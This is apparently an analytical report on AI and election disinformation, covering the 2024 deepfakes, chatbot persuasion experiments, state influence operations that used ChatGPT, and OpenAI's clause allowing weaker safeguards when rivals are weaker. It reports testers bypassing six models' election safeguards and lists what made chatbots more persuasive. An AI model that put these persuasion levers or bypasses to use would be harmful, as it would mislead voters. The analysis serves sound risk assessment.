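Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* describes two camps before the 2024 elections. One warned of a deluge of misinformation, while the other accepted that there might be more of it but expected little effect.

Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the six-step framework for marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan checked these predictions against events in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Candidates had translated speeches or improved their campaign material, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were political deception.

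For each deceptive case, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone skilled with Photoshop. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Most of the studies in Kapoor's earlier survey had left out this comparison.

In the best-known case, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who ordered it needed only one recording for all the calls, so the higher price of a human impersonator would hardly have mattered.

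Many people made disinformation without AI. Someone slowed down a video of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. The News Literacy Project, which recorded misinformation about the American election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common as AI-generated content. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI also didn't drive two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes.

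*Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a separate database and also found that deceptive items were only a fraction of political deepfakes, even during elections. But a member of the research team told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Deepfakes can have this effect without deceiving anyone, for example when they are obvious caricatures.

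The cost comparison is also incomplete because it prices each fake separately. A campaign that wants one video can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but 10,000 different videos at $300 each would cost $3 million. Although Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that AI added little to the fakes documented in 2024, their method can't show what it would add to an operation that depended on volume.

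### Why cheaper production might change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) explained in advance why the elections might turn out this way, and Simon and Altay made the same argument specifically about elections in *Generative AI and elections*. Each premise of the argument depends on assumptions about what the technology does and how audiences behave.

Lies were already easy to invent and free to read, and many false posts go unnoticed, so adding more would matter only if people wanted misinformation they could not find. This argument treats a model's output as more of what already existed. That is fair for a fake photograph of a politician, but less so for things that used to be expensive, such as fluent text in a language the propagandist doesn't speak or an individual reply to every reader.

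The next premise is that reach limits the effect of disinformation. A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and people have limited attention. If 1,000 false stories compete for 100,000 views, they average 100 views each. If a model raises the number of stories to 10,000, the average falls to 10. In the formula for risk, the number of attempts has risen tenfold and each one's chance of success has fallen to a tenth, so the total risk is unchanged.

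This argument holds only if writing and distribution remain separate jobs. A text generator does not supply followers or get past moderators, but a system that could run thousands of convincing accounts would do some of both. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues considered whether chatbots might befriend people on social media and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative at the moment". Researchers have since tested how well chatbots persuade in conversation. The researchers who ran the GPT-3 experiment also point out that propagandists can use the money they save on writing to pay for fake accounts and websites, so cheaper writing can extend their reach somewhat.

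Demand for misinformation is also thought to be limited. The average internet user sees very little of it, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they look for stories that fit what they already believe. Kapoor and Narayanan add that crude fakes succeed for this reason, because people don't closely examine messages they agree with, and more polish wouldn't persuade those who disagree.

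This premise assumes that people choose what they see and know roughly what they are choosing, which is doubtful when propaganda appears on what looks like an ordinary local news site. It also measures harm by the number of people who change their minds. But a small group that already believes a false story can still harass the people accused in it, and a steady supply of new material may keep the harassment going.

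Simon and colleagues also respond to the worry that models will make falsehoods more convincing by arguing that models can improve reliable news too. If a reader sees 50 reliable stories for every false one, and AI makes reliable news 10% more appealing, the reader sees 5 more reliable stories. To add 5 more false ones, AI would have to make falsehoods 500% more appealing, an increase 50 times as large. Simon and colleagues put the required ratio between 20 and 100. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats all stories as equally influential, when one false report on the eve of a vote could outweigh 50 accurate ones about something else.

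Some researchers doubt that personalised messages will work much better. They argue that targeted political advertising has had small effects and that language models know nothing about individual users. The first reason is a solid finding, but it concerns advertisements, and most people ignore those. The second is weak, since a propagandist could give the model a target's posts.

The argument is strongest for one-way messages to a broad public in rich democracies with competitive news media. Simon and colleagues say that most of their evidence comes from such countries and that they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan think their account of demand fits best where elections are close and polarised, and where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters.

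### The campaigns nobody found

Counts of known cases include only those someone detected, so a low count could mean that AI propaganda was rare or that it was common and well hidden. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had predicted that models would make campaigns harder to discover, and the count may be least reliable for campaigns where models had that effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that *WIRED*'s database may have many missing entries, but reply that other lists are of similar size. The German Marshall Fund's has 133 entries, and it began earlier, in September 2023. Similar totals are weak evidence of completeness, however, because two lists can both be short and have little in common. The overlap between the lists would be more informative, because it can be used to estimate the total number of cases, just as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many individuals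 turn up in two separate catches. The estimated total would be about 170 if 60 of *WIRED*'s 78 cases were also on the German Marshall Fund's list, but over 500 if only 20 were. Both estimates would be too low if the two lists missed the same obscure cases.

A better reply is that a campaign must reach many people to have a large effect, and a false story that reaches many people is hard to hide. Journalists and fact-checkers would notice the story even if they never learned that AI had written it. The objection therefore weakens the claim that propagandists seldom used AI much more than it weakens the claim that AI did not swing elections. Private conversations are an exception, because thousands of people could each receive a different message that no one else sees.

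The counts also address a somewhat different fear from the original one, since OpenAI, CSET and Goldstein's group were worried about text. The deceptive cases that Kapoor and Narayanan describe are images, recordings and videos, which people can often recognise as artificial. People can rarely tell when articles and comments are machine-written, and *Generative propaganda* documents at least one state-backed website that used AI to produce more text. The evidence from 2024 is fairly good on deepfakes but much thinner on text.

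### Exaggerated, premature or averted

People who call the early fears mistaken may mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the warnings came too early, or that precautions averted the harm. Each claim leads to different expectations about the next model.

If the danger was exaggerated, better models should make little difference, because people's attention and their demand for disinformation will still be limited. The prevalence of cheap fakes supports this view, as does the finding that GPT-3's articles were no more persuasive than the propaganda they imitated. Exaggeration is the best available explanation for why fears about single fakes and articles aimed at the general public were revised downward.

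If the warnings were premature, the harm should arrive once models are good enough. This explanation fits GPT-2, which failed half the time on easy topics, but it fits GPT-3 less well. By December 2021, a model could write articles almost as persuasive as real propaganda, yet the 2024 elections passed without the predicted surge in disinformation. If the fears about articles were merely early, something other than model ability must explain the delay, such as slow adoption by propagandists. Whether the warnings were also premature about models holding long conversations or running networks of accounts remains open, because the evidence up to 2024 hardly tests those abilities.

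The weakest claim is that developers' precautions averted the harm. OpenAI's staged release can explain why little harm appeared for nine months in 2019, but anyone could download the full model after that. Meta's far more capable LLaMA became available in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale voter persuasion attributed to it. Staged releases can also fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

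Monitoring by developers probably didn't achieve much either. Musser calculated that if a propagandist had no alternative, a developer could make its model not worth using by catching one in ten of the propagandist's outputs and blocking the account each time. But if an open model is 90% as good, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign, because the propagandist would switch to the open model.

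Societal defences may have done more. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact observes that nobody repeated the stunt, although a single case can't establish that the penalties were the reason. Simon and colleagues attribute the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals. If they are right, misinformation has limited reach partly because people work to contain it. It could spread further if newspapers closed or platforms cut their moderators, even if the models stayed the same.

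## Disinformation since 2025: persuasive chatbots, automated accounts and weaker defences

If journalists, fact-checkers and moderators helped to contain misinformation in 2024, assessments of marginal risk should change when there are fewer of them. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, and American agencies have since cut the offices that tracked foreign propaganda. The models have also changed. Simon and colleagues mainly considered systems that write articles and make pictures, but a chatbot can also argue with people individually. Their sceptical case relied on people having limited attention and limited demand for misinformation. Both premises are weaker than they were in 2024, although there is still little evidence that anyone has exploited this on a large scale.

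### How far a conversation changes people's minds

In the GPT-3 experiments, people read an article and then gave their opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants could argue back. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

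GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the effect was 52% larger in conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made a chatbot persuasive.

| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.5 points |
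| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 points |

Personalising messages added little, as the sceptics had predicted. Supplying facts helped much more, and the models that made the most checkable claims tended to be the most persuasive. When the researchers selected the replies of a small open model that can run on a laptop, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer could therefore not keep persuasive chatbots away from propagandists by withholding its best model.

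Many of the models' claims were wrong, although 81% were accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

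The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist could probably be just as persuasive with true but one-sided facts, and fact-checkers couldn't label those false.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters in four experiments, which covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards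 her on a 100-point scale.

The shifts in the four experiments were well above those researchers usually find for political advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when they supported right-wing positions. The studies agree closely but are not fully independent, because Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both.

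### The comparison with human persuaders

A campaign could pay people to persuade others, so AI can be compared with human persuaders as well as with a control group that has no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled groups of people: members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. After the AI beat the debaters, most of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it, and then returned to the study.

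| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| The same coached debaters, against AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 points | 0.0 points |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but by less than 5 points more than elite debaters did. Its lead over the debaters came from the amount of text it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI sent 294 words almost at once. When AI had to write at human speed and length, its lead disappeared.

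This limits what AI adds to a covert campaign. An account that poses as an ordinary voter would arouse suspicion if it answered every message with 300 words within a second. If it writes at a human pace, it loses its advantage over a well-coached debater, but it would still be about as persuasive, and one propagandist could run thousands of such accounts.

Hiring people to do the same would be expensive. The members of the public in the experiment earned £12 an hour and the median conversation took 14 minutes, so each conversation cost about £2.80 in wages, and a million would cost £2.8 million. A model writes about 1,800 words per conversation, which probably cost a few pence to generate. In the formula for risk, AI improves the chance of success somewhat, but it could greatly increase the number of attempts.

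In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, everyone in the experiments had to type, which gave AI an advantage, and the canvassers might have done better face to face.

### Whether people will have the conversation

A chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it, and the participants in these experiments had agreed to do so for money. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this objection to their own 2025 results, calling it a "critical bottleneck". Their participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have been interested. However, people who sign up for paid surveys have already decided to give a stranger their attention. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them,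 so, as Nature Asia points out, it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real politics.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters use it. If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, and 1% of voters talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. If a third of that effect survives until election day, the remaining shift is about 0.03 points, which could matter only in an extremely close race. If 20% of voters talked to it, the remaining shift would be about 0.7 points, enough to matter in many more races.

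Few people seek out political conversations with chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using one for information about that year's elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes the political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of real chatbot conversations, in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer were for a judgement, such as whom to vote for.

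A propagandist also has no control over an ordinary chatbot's instructions. The chatbot's developer does, and already has an audience, but these experiments provide no evidence that any developer has used its chatbot for propaganda. Everyone else has to start the conversation, for example by replying to people on social media or texting them. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to do this, a possibility that Simon and colleagues had set aside as speculative in 2023. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people reply or change their minds.

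### What propagandists have done with AI

*Generative propaganda* provides the best before-and-after evidence on a real operation. It analyses nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, from before and after its operators began using AI. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed the site in December 2023. With AI, the operators roughly doubled their output, and their articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

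This is close to what Musser's cost calculations had predicted. The site did not necessarily reach twice as many readers, since the extra articles may have competed with the old ones for the same audience. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, made 587 separate items in eight months, most of them with AI tools, though this count also measures output, not readership. The researchers who tracked the campaign attributed its increased output to free consumer software, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

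Propagandists linked to China have used AI for smaller deceptions. In a campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", they used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming the game had provoked a backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

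An Iranian campaign came closer to reaching a real audience. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts behind the campaign. The operatives invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operatives also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

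The contrast supports the sceptics' view that audiences are hard to reach. Comments from unknown accounts were easy to produce but got little attention, while articles in established outlets could reach those outlets' existing readers. But AI helped the operatives get into those outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have found such authentic writing much harder a few years earlier. Better writing can therefore secure distribution for an operative working in a foreign language, although the sceptics had treated writing and distribution as separate jobs.

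OpenAI banned a Russian operation at the same time, and AI seems to have added less to that one. Its operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had killed Poles. The operatives sometimes took credit for things they had not done, but one of the school events did take place, and a Polish news report about it led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

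These cases are not a representative sample. OpenAI can investigate people who use its own service, but it can't see anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. More competent operatives may also avoid using an American company's chatbot to describe their work to their bosses.

A 2026 article in *Science* warned that networks of AI personas could coordinate with little human direction. Each persona would have its own history and style, join a community, and adjust its messages to people's reactions. Together, they could make an unpopular opinion look widely shared. Such a network would undermine the argument about reach, because it would distribute propaganda as well as write it. The campaigns that OpenAI and others have documented fall well short of this, and the failure of the Iranian comments suggests that many accounts are not enough to get people's attention.

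### When chatbots repeat propaganda

Propaganda can also reach people through chatbots and search engines they already trust. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on X within a day. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when testers asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

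Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. This kind of deception was therefore not new, and better video tools may have added little to it. Chatbots add a confident answer for someone who wants to check a rumour. The sceptics' premise about demand does not cover that person, who is looking for the truth. However, the testers showed only that the chatbots would repeat the claim. The number of voters who asked about it is unknown, so the chatbots' audience cannot be compared with the 850,000 viewers on X.

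Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials and researchers fear foreign governments will "groom" chatbots by filling the web with propaganda for them to absorb. A chatbot may also repeat propaganda because of a data void, a subject on which nobody has yet published anything reliable. It then has no other source to draw on, whether or not anyone was trying to influence it. According to the Council's article, a data void is the more likely explanation for the Talarico case, and Storm-1516 was probably not targeting chatbots.

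If grooming works, chatbots should keep repeating false claims after journalists have debunked them, whereas if data voids are the problem, the errors should be concentrated in new or obscure stories. Most of the evidence supports the data void explanation. In one study, models rejected 93% of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. The stories that fact-checkers choose may also be better known, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

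Chatbots may be better at challenging false stories than the search engines they are replacing. In a test that Huo (2026) describes in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 (15%), as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

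A chatbot may therefore have a negative marginal risk for this kind of propaganda compared with a search engine. However, the test is small, and it used different definitions of failure for the two tools. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. This standard is lenient because a reader might click on a false link even when the page also has a true one, so the test may understate the chatbots' advantage.

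The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and far more people see them than get news from chatbots. In 2026, 77% of American adults saw such summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Only 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). An assessor who tested only the chatbots would therefore get a reassuring result about the product that fewer people use.

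### Fewer people watching

Many of the defences that the sceptics relied on have weakened in the United States. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers there with notes written by users. The federal cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the State Department each cut the offices that shared information with companies about foreign influence operations, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Federal cooperation with states and industry had also weakened before the 2026 midterms, according to sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped write the 2023 forecast about automated influence operations, had already lost its leaders and much of its staff in 2024.

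Like slower software updates, these cuts can increase a model's marginal risk even if the model stays the same. If a platform removes 80% of fake accounts instead of 90%, twice as many remain, including those unrelated to AI, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to AI.

Weaker fact-checking may also make chatbots less reliable. If models reject more false stories when they can find a fact-check, a decline in fact-checking will leave them with more data voids. A chatbot's good score in August 2026 may partly depend on the work of organisations that are losing money and staff.

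The cuts also weaken the evidence about influence operations. Fewer investigators are looking for them, so a low count of known cases is less reassuring, and more of the remaining evidence comes from AI developers, who decide what to publish about their own users. An assessor comparing the number of campaigns found in 2024 with the number found in 2026 has to account for the drop in investigators.

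Fakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise. Video generators such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, produce realistic scenes with matching sound. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Testers easily bypassed the election safeguards of six popular models, as Norden and Harris (2026) describe in *The Second AI Election*.

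### What the American midterms add

By November 2026, AI was common in American political campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks its count is too low because AI is hard to detect. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton, and another showed a Democratic candidate laughing at cards with slogans celebrating terrorism.

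That increase is far too large to be a counting error, but it doesn't measure harm. Most political advertising money goes on airtime, which the campaigns might have bought anyway, and an AI-generated advertisement can be honest or an obvious caricature. To estimate the marginal risk, researchers would have to ask what the same campaigns would have shown without AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for the deepfakes of 2024. The campaigns could have used actors and misleading editing, as attack advertisements did long before generative models.

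Russia, China and Iran were also active around the midterms, according to Drozdiak's sources, who described Russia as the most aggressive. But it wasn't clear in mid-October whether these governments were using AI to plan large campaigns against the elections, as they had done elsewhere. The Talarico video, which appeared five days later, is good evidence that a foreign group used a probable deepfake in a close and important race, but it doesn't show how many votes the video changed.

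Bode and Groome report that in an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, chatbots answered most questions about where, when and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The errors are worrying if they cause someone to miss a deadline, but they were ordinary mistakes, so they belong in a different assessment from propaganda.

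The midterms weaken the claim that AI is marginal to political communication, but they don't yet contradict the narrower claim that AI has not changed election results. The sceptics' argument remains strongest for one-way messages from unknown sources, which still have trouble getting attention, and weakest for chatbots that hold conversations or answer questions, because a growing number of people choose to use them.

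### Why companies classify persuasion differently

Developers and regulators have responded to this evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies following its safety chapter must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

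| Document | Treatment of persuasion | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | No longer tracked | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, felt at once or impossible to remedy |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Named as a systemic risk | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
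| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Added as harmful manipulation | Severe harm from substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |

New evidence could explain part of the disagreement, because Hackenburg and colleagues first released their results in July 2025, after OpenAI's decision. But the difference in criteria is enough to produce it on its own. Suppose everyone accepts that a chatbot can shift political opinions by 10 points, that a third of the effect lasts a month, and that the chatbot costs far less than human persuaders. Persuasion is then measurable, and it probably counts as "net new" under OpenAI's rules, since nobody could have held millions of such conversations at that price with the tools of 2021. It still fails OpenAI's test if the harm is spread thinly over many people, builds up over months and leaves time for a response. The same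 facts could qualify under the European code, which covers distorted beliefs in a large population.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list but said it would still address the problem through its rules on political campaigning, its guidelines for how models should behave, and investigations like the one that exposed the Iranian journalists. Those measures are reasonable for misuse that the company can observe. But an investigation begins after people have started using the model, whereas a tracked category can delay a release until safeguards are ready.

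OpenAI's severity criterion is defensible for a framework about catastrophes, because a company that treated every harmful ability as a potential catastrophe would have little attention left for risks such as pandemics. Google DeepMind's approach also has a practical weakness. The company has to decide when a change in beliefs leads to severe harm, and nobody knows how much harm a 10-point shift in a survey corresponds to.

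The immediacy criterion works poorly for elections. It is based on the assumption that gradual harm leaves time for a remedy, but an election has a fixed date and its result is very hard to reverse. The accusation against Talarico appeared after early voting had begun, so a correction the following week would have come too late for anyone who had voted by then.

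## When developers measure risk against their competitors

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, it also added a rule that lets it relax its safeguards against the risks it still tracks if a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second, so strict safeguards on the second would cost money and obstruct legitimate users without preventing the attack.

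Under such a rule, a developer accepts that its model is dangerous and uses a rolling baseline to decide how much protection the model needs. By contrast, the thresholds described earlier use a rolling baseline to help a developer decide whether a new model is dangerous.

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for doing so.

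Google DeepMind's rule was mainly about theft, and the company might lower the recommended security for a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security could do much the same things. This is the easiest version of such a rule to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the European code of practice also allows this comparison with open models for security, but they find it unclear whether it does so for other safeguards.

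Other industries rarely reason this way. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues mention is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but regulators supervise those laboratories closely.

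### OpenAI's conditions

Before using its clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model has reached the High or Critical threshold and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

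Having stronger safeguards than the rival is a weak requirement if the rival is very careless. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse, safeguards that stop 51% would meet the requirement. The judgement about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves.

Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, but a rival's conduct can influence OpenAI's decisions without it. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the safeguards for each release that the framework covers and considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. If the group accepted weaker safeguards for a new model partly because of that baseline, OpenAI might not regard this as using the clause. However, the company promises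 to publish its reasoning for major releases, which could still reveal the comparison.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for meeting legal requirements, has a rule that sounds stricter. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The rule does not mention competitors, so a competitor's carelessness would be a weak justification for deploying a model above that level. But the rule gives no figure for acceptable risk.

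### Judging a rival's model from outside

Williams and colleagues list three things a developer must show before claiming that relaxing its safeguards is harmless: the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and matching the rival would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Developers struggle to measure what their own models can do, and a rival's model is harder still. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, even with full access to the model. A competitor may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, and doing this routinely would help.

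Safeguards are even harder to judge. A company may keep some secret so that attackers can't study them, and others, such as removing dangerous material before training, may not show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone a competitor's.

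If a company has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three points, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all three. Its errors may also be biased, because a company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards has a motive to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's precautions.

Open-weight rivals are much easier to assess. Anyone can download and test them, and the assessor can assume that a determined attacker will remove the safeguards. If developers use these clauses at all, they could most credibly claim to have confirmed the facts when the rival model is open-weight.

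### Attackers who do not switch

Even a company with perfect information about its rival has to predict what attackers will do. In an invented example, 100 people want a model's help with an attack. The company's safeguards stop 90% of those who use its model, and the rival's stop 50%. The company considers relaxing its safeguards to stop only 60%. Everyone who knows about the rival's model and can use it does so, and the rest use the company's.

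| People able to use the rival's model | Get help before the change | Get help after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 22 | 43 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |

The company's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's in every row, but the change is harmless only in the first. If 30 people can use the rival's model, relaxing the safeguards nearly doubles the number who get help.

Even the first row is too favourable, because it assumes that people give up after one refusal. Suppose the 50 people the rival's safeguards stop then try the company's model, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The total would be 55 before the change and 70 after. Relaxing the company's safeguards would raise the total unless the rival's model already helped everyone who asked.

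Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which the total risk of misuse would stay the same if the models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, especially if nobody has published the relevant test results. They may choose a famous model over a more helpful one they have never heard of. OpenAI's requirement of public acknowledgement is awkward here because attackers would learn from the announcement that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and that OpenAI's model has become easier to misuse.

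Attackers can usually switch models easily, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require suitable hardware and some technical skill. The rival models that a company can assess most easily may therefore be the hardest for an unskilled attacker to use. This matters a good deal in biology, where the main worry is that models will help novices. A well-funded hacking group would have much less trouble switching.

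The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. As the discussion of biological weapons showed, two models together can complete a task that neither can complete alone. Relaxing the safeguards on one may then add risk even if an attacker already has the other.

### Why accidents are different

The argument about switching applies to people who are looking for harmful help, not to someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom and gets dangerous advice. If a second company relaxes its safeguards against bad health advice or against encouraging suicide, its users face a new danger, even if another company's users already faced the same one. The total harm depends on how many people use either model.

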